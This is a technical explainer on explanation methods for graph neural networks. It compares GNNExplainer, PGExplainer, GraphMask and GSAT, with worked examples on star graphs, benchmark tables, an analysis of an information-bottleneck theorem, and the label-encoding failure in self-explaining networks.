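The gate network has about 2,700 trainable parameters for graph classification, regardless of graph size. Explaining 1,000 predictions with GNNExplainer takes 100,000 to 300,000 training steps, while training PGExplainer on 30 graphs takes 900 steps with one draw per graph, after which each explanation needs a single pass. Luo and colleagues measured a speed-up of up to 108 times, but they counted GNNExplainer's training time and not PGExplainer's.

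They also found that high temperatures worked well, and lowered the temperature only from 5 to 2 during training. For an edge with a score of zero, 80% of the sampled mask values lie between 0.39 and 0.61 at the start and between 0.25 and 0.75 at the end. PGExplainer therefore trains mostly on weighted graphs and rarely on anything close to a subgraph.

### GraphMask's gates cannot use later layers

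GraphMask also trains a gate network on many graphs, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues restrict what it receives. The gate on an edge in layer $k$ depends only on the vectors of the edge's two nodes before that layer and on the message between them:

$$\log\alpha_{u,v}^{(k)} = W_2^{(k)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathrm{LN}\left(W_1^{(k)}\left[h_u^{(k-1)};\, h_v^{(k-1)};\, m_{u,v}^{(k)}\right]\right)\right)$$

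ReLU sets negative entries to zero, LN rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread, and $W_1^{(k)}$ and $W_2^{(k)}$ are trainable matrices. The resulting score determines a Hard Concrete gate.

Each explanation requires running the trained network twice. The first run uses the complete graph and supplies the inputs for all the gates. The second applies the gates layer by layer, replacing dropped messages with the learned baseline, so later layers compute their messages from the altered node vectors. If the output stays the same, Schlichtkrull and colleagues consider the dropped messages superfluous. A training step takes at most twice as long as one for the network under study.

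The restriction prevents the gate network from first inferring the model's prediction and then keeping only the evidence for it. PGExplainer has no such restriction. It takes the final node vectors as input, and in graph classification only the readout and the last classification step come after them. But GraphMask's restriction is weaker in the upper layers, because the node vectors there may already contain much of the information that determines the prediction.

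### Counting coloured edges

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested these ideas on star graphs, in which 6 to 12 outer nodes each have an edge to one central node. Each edge has a colour, and each query contains two of the colours. A one-layer GNN predicts whether the first colour has more edges than the second, and the trained network was right every time. It can only do this by counting the edges of both colours, so the expected explanation is every edge of either colour.

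In a star graph with three black edges, two blue edges and four in other colours, the network needs the five black and blue edges to determine whether black outnumbers blue. But a mask that keeps only one black edge gives the same result, since one black edge outnumbers zero blue ones. Its precision is 100%, because every edge it keeps belongs to the expected explanation, but its recall is only 20%, because it keeps one of the five expected edges. When black does not outnumber blue, the smallest mask that preserves the result is empty, because zero black edges do not outnumber zero blue ones.

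This is hindsight bias, and nothing in fitting a mask to one graph discourages it. The one-edge mask and the five-edge mask both preserve the model's prediction, so the fitting favors the one-edge mask, which has the lower penalty.

GraphMask's gate network can't single out one black edge. All nodes in a star start with the same vector, which encodes the query, and the message depends only on the query and the edge's colour. For a given query, edges of the same colour therefore get the same gate probability. The table shows the answers when we keep whole colours and delete the rest, on the star above and on another with the numbers of black and blue edges swapped:

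| Colours kept | 3 black, 2 blue | 2 black, 3 blue |
|---|---|---|
| None | no (wrong) | no |
| Black | yes | yes (wrong) |
| Blue | no (wrong) | no |
| Black and blue | yes | no |

The rule gets both graphs right only if it keeps both colours. A gate network with access to the answer could keep fewer edges by keeping only the black ones when the answer is yes and none when it is no. Training on many graphs therefore doesn't remove hindsight bias by itself. Schlichtkrull and colleagues never tested a shared gate network with access to later layers, so we don't know how much withholding that access contributed to their results.

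They didn't test PGExplainer on this task, but it would fail for another reason. It uses node vectors but not messages, and an edge's colour never reaches the outer node's vector, so all edges in a star would get the same score.

The published results are below, in percent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
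|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest subgraph | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck with noise | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, shared gate network | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The two versions of GraphMask give the most informative comparison, because they share the same penalty, gates and learned baseline. In the per-graph version, each gate has its own trainable parameter, and the F1 score falls from 99.4 to 41.2. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave GNNExplainer its best F1 score on validation data, so its low score isn't due to a badly chosen cut-off.

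Integrated gradients also explains one graph at a time, yet it found most of the edges. It adds up the gradient for each edge as the edge's weight rises from 0 to 1, without searching for a small mask. The bias therefore comes from optimising a mask for one known answer, not from explaining graphs individually. The task also suits a shared rule unusually well, because the network treats all edges of the same colour alike.

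GraphMask implementations differ, so it helps to check which one a software package uses. The code that Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov released includes the star-graph task and an option to compare the mask with the expected edges. The PyTorch Geometric version trains a new gate network for each prediction it explains. In the star with three black and two blue edges, this network would still have to treat all edges of the same colour alike, but it could keep the three black edges and drop the two blue ones. Its recall would be 60%, which is higher than if it kept only one edge, but the explanation would still omit all the evidence against the answer.

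### What GNNExplainer's gradients do

He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, explain why GNNExplainer omits such evidence. Suppose a network gives the answer "yes" with probability $\sigma(z)$. For the gate $\omega_e$ on edge $e$, the slope of the loss without penalties is

$$\frac{\partial\left(-\log\sigma(z)\right)}{\partial\omega_e} = -\left(1-\sigma(z)\right)\frac{\partial z}{\partial\omega_e}$$

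The factor $1-\sigma(z)$ is always positive, so only the sign of the edge gradient $\partial z/\partial\omega_e$ determines whether training opens or closes the gate. The best gate value is 1 if the edge gradient is positive at every gate value, and 0 if it is always negative. Since the size penalty also closes the gates of irrelevant edges, an edge that makes the prediction less likely gets the same gate value as an edge that has no effect on it.

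In the star graph, let $z$ be the number of black edges minus the number of blue ones. The edge gradient is +1 for black, −1 for blue and 0 for the other colours. Even without a size penalty, training closes the gates on the blue edges, which limits recall to 60%.

The penalty can then remove black edges as well. With no blue edges left, keeping zero, one, two or three black edges gives a loss of 0.69, 0.31, 0.13 or 0.05. The third edge lowers the loss by only 0.08, so a penalty of 0.1 per edge removes it, and a penalty of 0.2 removes the second too. The problem is worse when the network is more confident. If each edge changed $z$ by 5 instead of 1, the third black edge would lower the loss by less than 0.0001, and even the penalty of 0.005 that Ying and colleagues used would remove it.

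The entropy penalty mostly speeds up these choices. As He and colleagues point out, the gates start near 0.5 on average, where the entropy has no slope, so the first training step moves each gate according to its edge gradient and the size penalty. The entropy term then pushes the gate further in the same direction.

To test the analysis, they trained a one-layer linear network to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, which is nearly the star-graph task. They compared GNNExplainer with a baseline that scores an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. The two masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means they are proportional. On a four-layer network that predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node, the similarity was 0.85.

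As a remedy for two-class tasks, He and colleagues also suggest running GNNExplainer again with the opposite label as its target, which recovers the opposing evidence. In the red-and-blue task, subtracting the second mask from the first gave a similarity of 0.97 with the edge gradients. But computing those gradients takes a single backward pass, so training two masks has little benefit for a network this simple.

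The proof holds only if each edge gradient keeps the same sign as the gate moves between 0 and 1. Few edges broke this condition on real node-classification data, but almost all did in graph classification. The proof doesn't cover these cases, although the graph-classification masks still resembled the positive-gradient baseline. He and colleagues attribute this resemblance partly to GNNExplainer's penalties. The proof also treats edges one at a time, so it may miss evidence that depends on several edges together.

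They leave methods with a shared gate network, such as PGExplainer, to future work. PGExplainer's training uses the same kind of edge gradients but combines them over many edges and graphs before each update, so an edge's final score need not follow the sign of its own gradient.

### The layers of a question-answering network

Unlike the star graphs, real tasks rarely have a known correct explanation, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues also studied a three-layer GNN that answers questions from a set of documents. Its nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities. Edges connect mentions that have the same name, appear in the same document or refer to the same thing, and a fourth type of edge connects all remaining pairs.

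The shared GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%. Removing a random quarter of the kept edges lowered accuracy further, to 55.2%, so the mask had not simply kept edges that didn't matter. The methods disagreed sharply about where in the network the important edges were. The table shows how each method divided its kept edges, or its total score, among the layers, and the network's accuracy after removing all edges from that layer:

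| Layer | GraphMask, shared | GraphMask, per graph | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | Accuracy without layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 51.6% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 33.1% |
| Middle | 28.8% | 8.6% | 11.9% | 33.0% | 41.6% |
| Top | 19.6% | 91.0% | 83.8% | 55.7% | 52.0% |

Removing the bottom layer's edges hurt performance most, which agrees with the shared mask. The masks fitted to single graphs instead kept almost only top-layer edges. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that most of GNNExplainer's masks kept only top-layer edges pointing to the predicted answer. Those edges are enough to reproduce the answer once we know it, but they don't show how the network arrived at it.

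The layer-removal test supports the shared mask's ordering of the layers more than its exact percentages. Accuracy was 45.2% with the edges removed from every layer, but 33.1% with only the bottom layer's edges removed. Since removing less information shouldn't reduce accuracy more, part of the fall to 33.1% probably comes from giving the upper layers unfamiliar inputs, the distribution shift described in the previous section.

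The shared mask also showed that the network collects evidence about rival answers. The edges it kept connected the predicted answer to the query in 72.1% of cases, and the average candidate to the query in 69.2%. A mask that keeps only edges into the predicted answer omits the evidence about its rivals.

Edges between mentions of the same thing turned out to be more useful than earlier work had suggested, when the network's designers found little benefit from them. GraphMask kept some of these edges, and only 2.3% of those also joined matching names, compared with 32.4% in the full data. The network seems to use them mainly when the names differ.

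In semantic role labelling, the task of identifying who did what to whom in a sentence, GraphMask kept only 4% of one network's messages and 16% of another's, with little effect on their F1 scores. These networks have built-in gates that scale each message, but a low gate value evidently doesn't mean that the message is unimportant, so the gate values can be misleading as an explanation. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped the 42% of messages with the lowest gate values, the F1 score fell by 16.1%.

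### What a shared rule costs

A shared gate network must be trained on graphs that resemble the ones it will explain. Luo and colleagues trained PGExplainer on between 1 and 30 examples, and its explanations improved and varied less between runs as they added more. A few examples were often enough on their synthetic data, where every example contains the same kind of motif. Training for longer doesn't make up for having too few graphs, because it can overfit the mask.

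Unusual graphs are harder for GraphMask to explain, because its tolerance limits only the average change in the output. If ten molecules in 1,000 are mutagenic because of a rare group, the shared gates can drop that group with little effect on the average, and dropping it lowers the size penalty. A mask fitted to one of the ten molecules would have to keep enough of the group to preserve the prediction.

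A bad shared rule can also fail in the same way on graph after graph. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compared the two explainers over ten random starts. The first four datasets below are node-classification tasks with planted houses, cycles or grids, and the scores are AUCs in percent:

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 74.2 | 97.4 |
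| BA-Community | 70.8 | 88.4 |
| Tree-Cycles | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Tree-Grid | 71.4 | 67.3 |
| BA-2Motifs | 49.9 | 13.3 |
| Mutag | 49.8 | 84.3 |

Luo and colleagues had reported that PGExplainer did best on all six datasets. Here it did worse than GNNExplainer on two of them. Its AUC of 13.3 on BA-2Motifs was far below the 50 expected from guessing, which means it usually ranked the motif's edges below the rest of the graph. GNNExplainer's masks were no better than guesses on that dataset, but they weren't systematically reversed. These scores measure agreement with the planted motif, so they don't show which explainer was more faithful to the network.

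Researchers face a similar choice when they look for circuits, small parts of a transformer's computation that are enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained one GNN on transformers with known circuits and applied it to 16 unseen cases, each a transformer paired with a task. They also adapted PGExplainer, fitting a new gate network to each case. The shared GNN had a median AUC of 94.6 and the separate fits had 95.0, too small a difference to favour either.

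Unlike the adapted PGExplainer, the shared GNN needed examples with known circuits, which are available only for specially constructed transformers. PGExplainer's gate network takes the transformer's parameters as input, not the individual prompt, so one mask has to work for every prompt in the task. The mask is fitted separately for each case, but it can't be tailored to a single known answer.

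## Explaining a finished network or training the network together with its mask

The explainers in the previous section all leave the network's weights fixed. Miao and colleagues argue that such post-hoc masks are hard to trust and that the network and its mask usually need to be trained together, as in GSAT. Their argument is convincing for finding patterns in data, but much less so for explaining a network already in use.

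### The case against post-hoc masks

Post-hoc explanation has two stages. Training first fits the network $f_\theta$ to whole graphs, then fits the extractor $q_\phi$ to the finished network:

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\max_\theta I(f_\theta(G);Y), \qquad \tilde\phi = \arg\max_\phi I(f_{\tilde\theta}(S);Y) \ \text{ with } S = q_\phi(G)$$

The second stage constrains $S$, for example with a size limit, and keeps the weights $\tilde\theta$ frozen. Miao and colleagues object that the frozen network was never trained on subgraphs, so its output on a subgraph can be a poor measure of how informative the subgraph is about the label.

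This can happen with the four-node network, which predicts class 1 when the readout exceeds 12. Keeping only edge a–c gives a readout of 11. Suppose that in the data every graph of class 1 has this edge and no other graph does. A classifier trained on subgraphs could then learn to rely on the edge. The frozen network predicts the wrong class from a–c alone, so there is no reason for a post-hoc explainer to select that edge.

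Miao and colleagues see this problem in GNNExplainer's results on BA-2Motifs, where the training loss stayed high and the explanations were poor. More aggressive optimisation can lower the loss, but it can also make the extractor overfit, selecting details that happen to separate the classes in the training graphs but are not generally related to the label.

Their main evidence of overfitting comes from Mutag. They trained each explainer with ten random seeds, each time on a separately trained network with about 90% accuracy. In the first 5 to 10 epochs, PGExplainer and GraphMask selected good explanations while their training loss was still high. With further training the loss fell, but the explanations got much worse. By the last epoch, average AUC was 60.9 for PGExplainer and 62.2 for GraphMask, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. Stopping early would have helped, and Miao and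 colleagues suspect this is why the original papers recommend so few epochs. But a user can't tell when to stop without annotated molecules.

The curves could also arise because the network partly relies on something other than the NO₂ and NH₂ groups, such as the carbon rings. The AUC measures agreement with those groups, so a mask that fits the network better could have a lower AUC. The training loss would fall under either explanation. The loss on molecules outside the explainer's training set would be more informative, because overfitting should eventually make it rise.

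The post-hoc explanations also varied widely between the ten networks. On Mutag, the AUC had a standard deviation of 17.1 points for PGExplainer and 9.0 for GraphMask, but only 0.5 for GSAT. Miao and colleagues consider this a weakness of post-hoc methods. But if equally accurate networks rely on different evidence, faithful explanations should differ too.

### How GSAT works

GSAT trains the extractor and the classifier as one model:

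1. A GNN runs on the complete graph and computes a vector for each node.
2. A small network takes the vectors of an edge's two nodes and computes the edge's keep probability $p_{uv}$.
3. GSAT samples a gate for each edge, using the Concrete relaxation with a temperature of 1 during training.
4. The same GNN runs again with the gates applied to the edges, and a separate final layer predicts the label.
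5. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus the KL penalty, which pulls each keep probability towards $r$.
6. To explain a prediction, the user ranks the edges by $p_{uv}$ and keeps as many of the top ones as needed.

The extractor and the classifier share all their weights except those of their last layers. The extractor computes the keep probabilities from the complete graph, so it can infer the label before it sets the gates.

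For molecules and MNIST-75sp, Miao and colleagues gate nodes instead, and an edge's gate is the product of the gates of its two nodes, so random deletion removes more edges. If every node has a keep probability of 0.7, an edge is kept in 49% of draws. At 0.5, the value they use for Mutag, it is kept in 25%.

The released GSAT code differs slightly from the published formula by applying the penalty to the sampled gates instead of the probabilities. Miao and colleagues found that this change made the results less sensitive to the settings. In November 2022, four months after presenting GSAT at a conference, they also corrected a bug in how the code averages edge weights in undirected graphs.

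A variant called GSAT* copies an existing network's weights into the shared GNN and continues training with the GSAT loss. Miao and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning and interpreting a pre-trained network, but the training changes the weights, so the explanation applies to the fine-tuned version.

### DIR, CAL and SMGNN

Other self-explaining GNNs select their subgraphs differently. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced DIR, which scores every edge and keeps a fixed share, such as the top 40%. It pairs this subgraph with the discarded parts of other graphs and penalises both the average loss and its variance across these pairings, so the prediction should not depend on the discarded part. *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced CAL, which divides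 each node and edge between a "causal" and a "trivial" graph, with two weights that add to 1. It trains the causal graph to predict the label and the trivial graph to give every class the same probability. It also adds trivial vectors from other graphs to the causal vector and requires the label to stay the same. SMGNN (Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) combines GSAT's extractor with size and entropy penalties, which take effect after ten epochs of training.

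The penalties of GSAT and SMGNN have the same optimum in an idealised case, despite their different forms. Azzolin and colleagues assume a perfect classifier and gates that are either fully open or at a resting value, which is $r$ for GSAT and 0 for a size penalty. Each fully open gate adds the same amount to the penalty, so the total loss is lowest when the open edges form the smallest subgraph that gives the correct label. Trained gates can take intermediate values, but joint training alone does not prevent the problems of smallest subgraphs described in the first section.

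### The 2022 benchmark

Miao and colleagues compared GSAT with three post-hoc explainers and two other self-explaining methods, DIR and the IB-subgraph method of Yu, Xu and colleagues. The table gives the average explanation AUC in percent for graph isomorphism networks:

| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif, $b=0.5$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 58.9 |
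| PGExplainer | 84.6 | 60.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| GraphMask | 92.5 | 62.2 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 66.7 |
| IB-subgraph | 86.1 | 91.0 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 62.9 | 47.3 |
| DIR | 82.8 | 64.4 | 32.4 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 49.1 |
| GSAT | 98.7 | 99.6 | 83.4 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| GSAT* | 97.4 | 97.8 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 83.6 |

These were strong results in 2022, though GMT has since improved on GSAT on several of these datasets. Joint training can't fully explain GSAT's results, because IB-subgraph and DIR also train jointly and often did worse than the post-hoc methods.

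The comparison on Mutag also puts the post-hoc methods at a disadvantage. Miao and colleagues scored them after the last epoch, when PGExplainer and GraphMask had already deteriorated, but scored the self-explaining methods at the epoch with the best validation performance on the prediction task. Luo and colleagues originally reported 87.3 for PGExplainer on Mutag, using a single selected network. GSAT's 99.6 is still well above that, but the gap is much smaller than the one in the table.

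These scores measure only agreement with the expected patterns. GSAT* reached an AUC of 83.6 on Spurious-Motif at $b = 0.9$ with a test accuracy of only 39.7%, not far above guessing. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained networks whose explanations closely matched the expected pattern while the networks also relied on attributes outside it.

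Joint training usually had little effect on accuracy. GSAT reached 96.2% on MNIST-75sp, compared with 95.7% for a plain graph isomorphism network. In the 2025 comparison by Azzolin and colleagues, GSAT and SMGNN both reached 79% on MUTAG, compared with 81% for the plain network.

### A theorem on spurious correlations

Miao and colleagues prove a result about when the information bottleneck excludes misleading clues such as the base graphs in Spurious-Motif. Suppose every graph $G$ contains a pattern $S^*$ such that

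$$Y = h(S^*) + \varepsilon$$

where $h$ is an invertible function and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $G$. They claim that, for any $\beta$ from 0 to 1, choosing $S = S^*$ maximises $I(S;Y) - \beta I(S;G)$.

The proof uses the chain rule $I(A;B,C) = I(A;B) + I(A;C \mid B)$, where the last term is the information that $C$ adds once $B$ is known. Applying the rule to each part of the objective gives

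$$I(S;Y) = I(Y;G,S) - I(G;Y \mid S), \qquad I(S;G) = I(G;S,Y) - I(G;Y \mid S)$$

The subgraph comes from the graph, so it adds nothing to what the graph reveals about the label, and $I(Y;G,S) = I(G;Y)$. The chain rule also splits $I(G;S,Y)$ into $I(G;Y) + I(G;S \mid Y)$. Substituting both results gives

$$I(S;Y) - \beta I(S;G) = (1-\beta)\,I(G;Y) - (1-\beta)\,I(G;Y \mid S) - \beta\, I(G;S \mid Y)$$

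The choice of subgraph does not affect $I(G;Y)$. The two subtracted terms can't be negative, so the objective is at its maximum when both are zero.

The term $I(G;Y \mid S)$ is the information about the label that the subgraph leaves out. It is zero for $S^*$ because only independent noise remains. It is positive for the base graph at $b = 0.9$ because the motif would remove the remaining uncertainty about the label. The term $I(G;S \mid Y)$ is the information about the graph that the subgraph contains beyond the label. It is positive for the motif and base together because the base varies within a class. Miao and colleagues argue that it is zero for $S^*$ because we can recover the pattern from the label as $S^* = h^{-1}(Y - \varepsilon)$.

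That last step fails when the noise makes the pattern uncertain, because we know $Y$ but not $\varepsilon$. For example, suppose there are two equally common patterns, one per class, and noise flips the label in one graph out of ten. This fits the theorem's form if the noise is added modulo 2. The pattern shares 0.53 bits of information with the label and 1 bit with the graph, so its objective is $0.53 - \beta$. An empty subgraph scores 0, which is better whenever $\beta$ is above 0.53. The theorem therefore holds only if the label determines the pattern exactly or $\beta$ is zero. GSAT's usual penalty weight, one divided by the number of edges, is far below 0.53, so this example is a problem for the theorem more than for the method.

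Invertibility is also a strong assumption, because it allows only one pattern per label. Spurious-Motif satisfies it if we ignore where the motif sits in the graph. Mutag violates it because NO₂ and NH₂ both count as reasons for the same label, and solubility violates it because many different groups can make a molecule insoluble.

Even when the assumptions hold, the proof shows only that the right pattern is an optimum, and there may be others. If every house in the data came with a tree and no other motif did, the tree would predict the label as well as the house does. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a subgraph that merely signals the label can also be optimal for GSAT, CAL and SMGNN, under conditions discussed in the next section.

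GSAT reduces the effect of misleading clues but does not eliminate it. At $b = 0.9$, using the network design from the DIR paper, ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 33.6%, DIR 39.9% and GSAT 53.1%. A network that fully recognised the motifs would classify nearly every graph correctly. GSAT* reached only 45.8%, possibly because it starts from weights that already rely on the base graph.

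### Joint training explains a different network

Suppose a company uses the network from the first section, which labels any molecule with a nitrogen atom mutagenic, and a chemist wants to know why the network rejected a particular compound. Training GSAT on the same data might produce a new network that looks for complete nitro groups and highlights them correctly. That explanation could be accurate for the chemistry and the new network, but it would still give the wrong reason for the original network's decision.

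Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) separate these two aims in *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI*. Sensitive patterns are the parts of the input that most affect a particular model's predictions. Decisive patterns determine the label in the task, whichever model we use. They compared eight post-hoc and five self-explaining methods, using three network designs and four scientific datasets made up of sets of points in space, such as atoms or particle hits. Two of them also developed GSAT.

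The two versions of Learnable Randomness Injection, which extends GSAT to points, were best at finding decisive patterns, with one or the other scoring highest in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and network design. Zhu and colleagues declined to compare post-hoc and self-explaining methods on sensitive patterns, because the self-explaining methods train new models. Miao and colleagues had likewise described post-hoc methods as "good at checking sensitivity" in their conference slides on GSAT.

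The comparison also gives a reason why accurate post-hoc masks can score badly on benchmarks. If a model's predictions depend only weakly on the annotated patterns, a faithful mask should differ from the annotation. Zhu and colleagues trained 50 models for each network design on two of the datasets and measured this dependence. It was generally weak, even though some models had accuracies as high as 98%, and it varied considerably with the random seed.

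Averaging post-hoc masks across separately trained models can make them more useful for studying the task. When Zhu and colleagues averaged the explanations of ten such models, the explanations matched the decisive patterns 7% to 13% better on average, depending on the dataset. In one case, PGExplainer's AUC rose from 49.6 to 94.7. Averaging several explanations of the same model worked much worse, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the models rather than the explainer. This supports Miao and colleagues' finding that post-hoc results depend on the pre-trained network, although that dependence is useful to anyone studying that particular network.

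Zhu and colleagues also found evidence that joint training changes what a network relies on. They applied six post-hoc methods to models trained with Learnable Randomness Injection and to ordinarily trained models of the same design. The explanations for the jointly trained models matched the decisive patterns better in 20 of 24 comparisons. This helps someone building a new model, but it confirms that explanations from a jointly trained model can't simply be applied to an existing one.

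Joint training doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation of the new network either. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen et al., 2023) finds several limitations in both such networks and the measures of faithfulness. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong et al., 2026) attributes part of the problem to training objectives that do not match faithfulness, and proposes optimising faithfulness directly.

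### Choosing by purpose

A post-hoc mask, learned with the network's weights fixed, is the right choice for auditing a network that is already making decisions. An explanation that looks odd may be what the audit is meant to find, so agreement with expert expectations is a poor reason to prefer one mask over another.

Researchers who want to know which patterns in the data predict the label can train the network together with its mask, or average post-hoc masks over several separately trained networks. Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to rely more on the decisive patterns, so a mask from a network that is barely more accurate than guessing is weak evidence about the task.

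If the network isn't in use yet, joint training can serve both purposes, as long as the jointly trained network is the one deployed.

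## Subgraphs that encode the answer instead of the evidence

In a self-explaining GNN, the classifier receives only the subgraph that the mask lets through, but the extractor computes the mask from the complete graph. The extractor can therefore determine the label itself and pass it on through its choice of subgraph, selecting one irrelevant part of the graph for one class and a different irrelevant part for the other. The classifier then only has to learn which part stands for which class. In this failure, called label encoding, the predictions are accurate and the classifier does use the explanation, which is small, but the explanation omits the evidence that decided the label.

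Joint training lets the extractor and the classifier develop a code in which the choice of subgraph conveys the answer. Post-hoc explainers are less prone to this failure because the network they explain has frozen weights and can't learn a new code.

### A majority of red or blue nodes

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues built a dataset called RBGV, after red, blue, green and violet, in which label encoding is easy to recognise. Each graph contains up to 100 red and blue nodes with random edges between them, plus exactly one green node and one violet node, which have no edges. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. Every graph has the green and violet nodes, so their presence carries no information about the label. Yet the following network never makes a mistake:

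| Graph | Extractor selects | Classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More blue than red | the violet node | 1 |
| Any other graph | the green node | 0 |

For a graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, the explanation is the violet node. The extractor chose it by counting the red and blue nodes, but the explanation omits all eight of them, so a user could reasonably conclude that violet nodes favour class 1. The code is also arbitrary, because swapping the code's two colours in both the extractor and the classifier leaves the predictions unchanged. A second network trained on the same data could therefore highlight violet for the opposite class.

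### The theorem and its conditions

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that a network of this kind can reach the lowest possible expected training loss. They assume that the label is a fixed function of the graph, without noise. They also assume a hard extractor, meaning that each gate is either fully open or at the method's resting value, which is $r$ for methods with GSAT's penalty and 0 for the others. At least one gate must be open. Finally, they assume that each class has its own node that appears in every graph, like the green and violet nodes above, and they call these nodes an anchor set.

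Under these conditions, the result covers GSAT, Learnable Randomness Injection, GMT-lin, SMGNN and CAL. The classifier is always right in each case, so its part of the loss is zero, and the rest of the proof shows that no other explanation has a lower penalty. In GSAT's penalty, which Learnable Randomness Injection and GMT-lin share, a gate at $r$ adds nothing and an open gate adds $-\ln r$. At least one gate must be open, so an explanation consisting of a single marked node has the lowest possible penalty. SMGNN's size penalty also counts just one node, and its entropy penalty is zero for a hard mask.

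CAL has no size penalty. It requires only that the discarded part favour no class and leave the prediction unchanged. The network can meet both requirements by mapping every discarded part to a vector of zeros, without separating causes from coincidences as CAL's penalties were meant to make it do.

Few real datasets have a distinct node for each class in every graph. A second theorem therefore replaces the nodes with harmless subgraphs, with one group per class. Each graph only has to contain at least one subgraph from the group for its class. If none of these subgraphs is larger than the true pattern, encoding the label with them gives a total loss no higher than showing the true pattern.

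Neither theorem covers DIR or a similar method called SUNNY, because both methods always keep a fixed share of the graph. The theorems also don't cover GMT-sam.

### Why compression favours a signal

GSAT's KL penalty shows how a compression penalty can be lower for a mask that encodes the answer than for one that marks the evidence. At $r = 0.7$, marking one node with a keep probability of 1 adds $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$ to the penalty. Marking a five-node pattern, such as the house in BA-2Motifs, adds 1.78. In RBGV, where the evidence consists of all the red and blue nodes, marking 100 of them would add 35.7.

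The difference is smaller in the actual loss, which multiplies the penalty by a weight. If the weight is one divided by the number of nodes, then in a graph of 25 nodes, selecting the signal instead of the house lowers the loss by $(1.78 - 0.36)/25 = 0.057$. By comparison, guessing between two equally common classes gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Training therefore consistently but weakly favors encoding the label, and a stronger penalty increases this effect.

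The information bottleneck itself doesn't rule out the signal either. The previous section rewrote its objective as

$$(1-\beta)\,I(G;Y) - (1-\beta)\,I(G;Y \mid S) - \beta\, I(G;S \mid Y)$$

Let $S$ be the signalling node. It determines the label, so the rest of the graph adds nothing about the label and $I(G;Y \mid S) = 0$. The label also determines which node the extractor selects, so $I(G;S \mid Y) = 0$. Both subtracted terms are zero, so $S$ reaches the objective's maximum, which is $1 - \beta$ bits for two equally common classes. GSAT's theorem on spurious correlations gives the same value for the true pattern.

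When several patterns can produce the same label, the signalling node scores higher than the evidence. Suppose there are four equally common patterns, two for each class. A subgraph that shows the pattern shares 1 bit with the label and 2 bits with the graph, so its objective is $1 - 2\beta$. The objective for the signalling node is still $1 - \beta$. Knowing which of the two patterns is present would help a reader, but the objective penalizes that extra information.

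### How the classifier reads the signal

In GSAT, the unmarked node doesn't disappear, because its gate stays at $r$. In the proof, the classifier therefore compares the two keep probabilities. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues point out that this needs very little machinery. A GNN can give the green and violet nodes separate positions in its vector, weight them by their gates and add them up. A single linear layer then computes

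$$P(\text{class } 1) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(p_{\text{violet}} - p_{\text{green}})\big)$$

With gates of 1 and 0.7 and $\alpha = 20$, the result is $\sigma(6)$, or 99.8%.

The comparison works because the classifier receives the probabilities, or at least soft gates. With strict on/off gates at $r = 0.7$, the unmarked node would also be on in 70% of draws. The classifier couldn't distinguish the two nodes in those draws, and guessing would give it an overall accuracy of 65%. GSAT trains with soft Concrete gates, where a keep probability of 1 gives a gate of exactly 1 and an unmarked gate always stays below 1, so the classifier can still distinguish the nodes.

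Strict gates would increase the penalty for label encoding but not prevent it. The extractor could keep one node always on for class 1 and always off for class 0. At $r = 0.7$, the penalty is 0.36 for class 1 and 1.20 for class 0. The average is 0.78, less than half the penalty for marking a five-node pattern.

The extractor also has to get information about the label to the node it marks. In an ordinary message-passing network, the isolated violet node would have the same vector, and therefore the same gate, in every graph, so it couldn't signal the label. The networks in these experiments add a summary of the whole graph to every node's update, so even an isolated node's vector can reflect the colour counts. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues say that the theorem is valid for any network design. A suitable extractor does exist as a mathematical function, but a particular GNN may be unable to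 compute it. Without a global summary, the signal has to come from nodes that messages from the evidence can reach, which is a much weaker restriction in small molecules than in large graphs.

### What ordinary training produces

Both theorems prove that an optimal network can encode the label, but they don't prove that training will find such a network. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues note that gradient descent can still lead to an explanation that shows the evidence. They trained GSAT, SMGNN and DIR with their normal losses to see what happens in practice.

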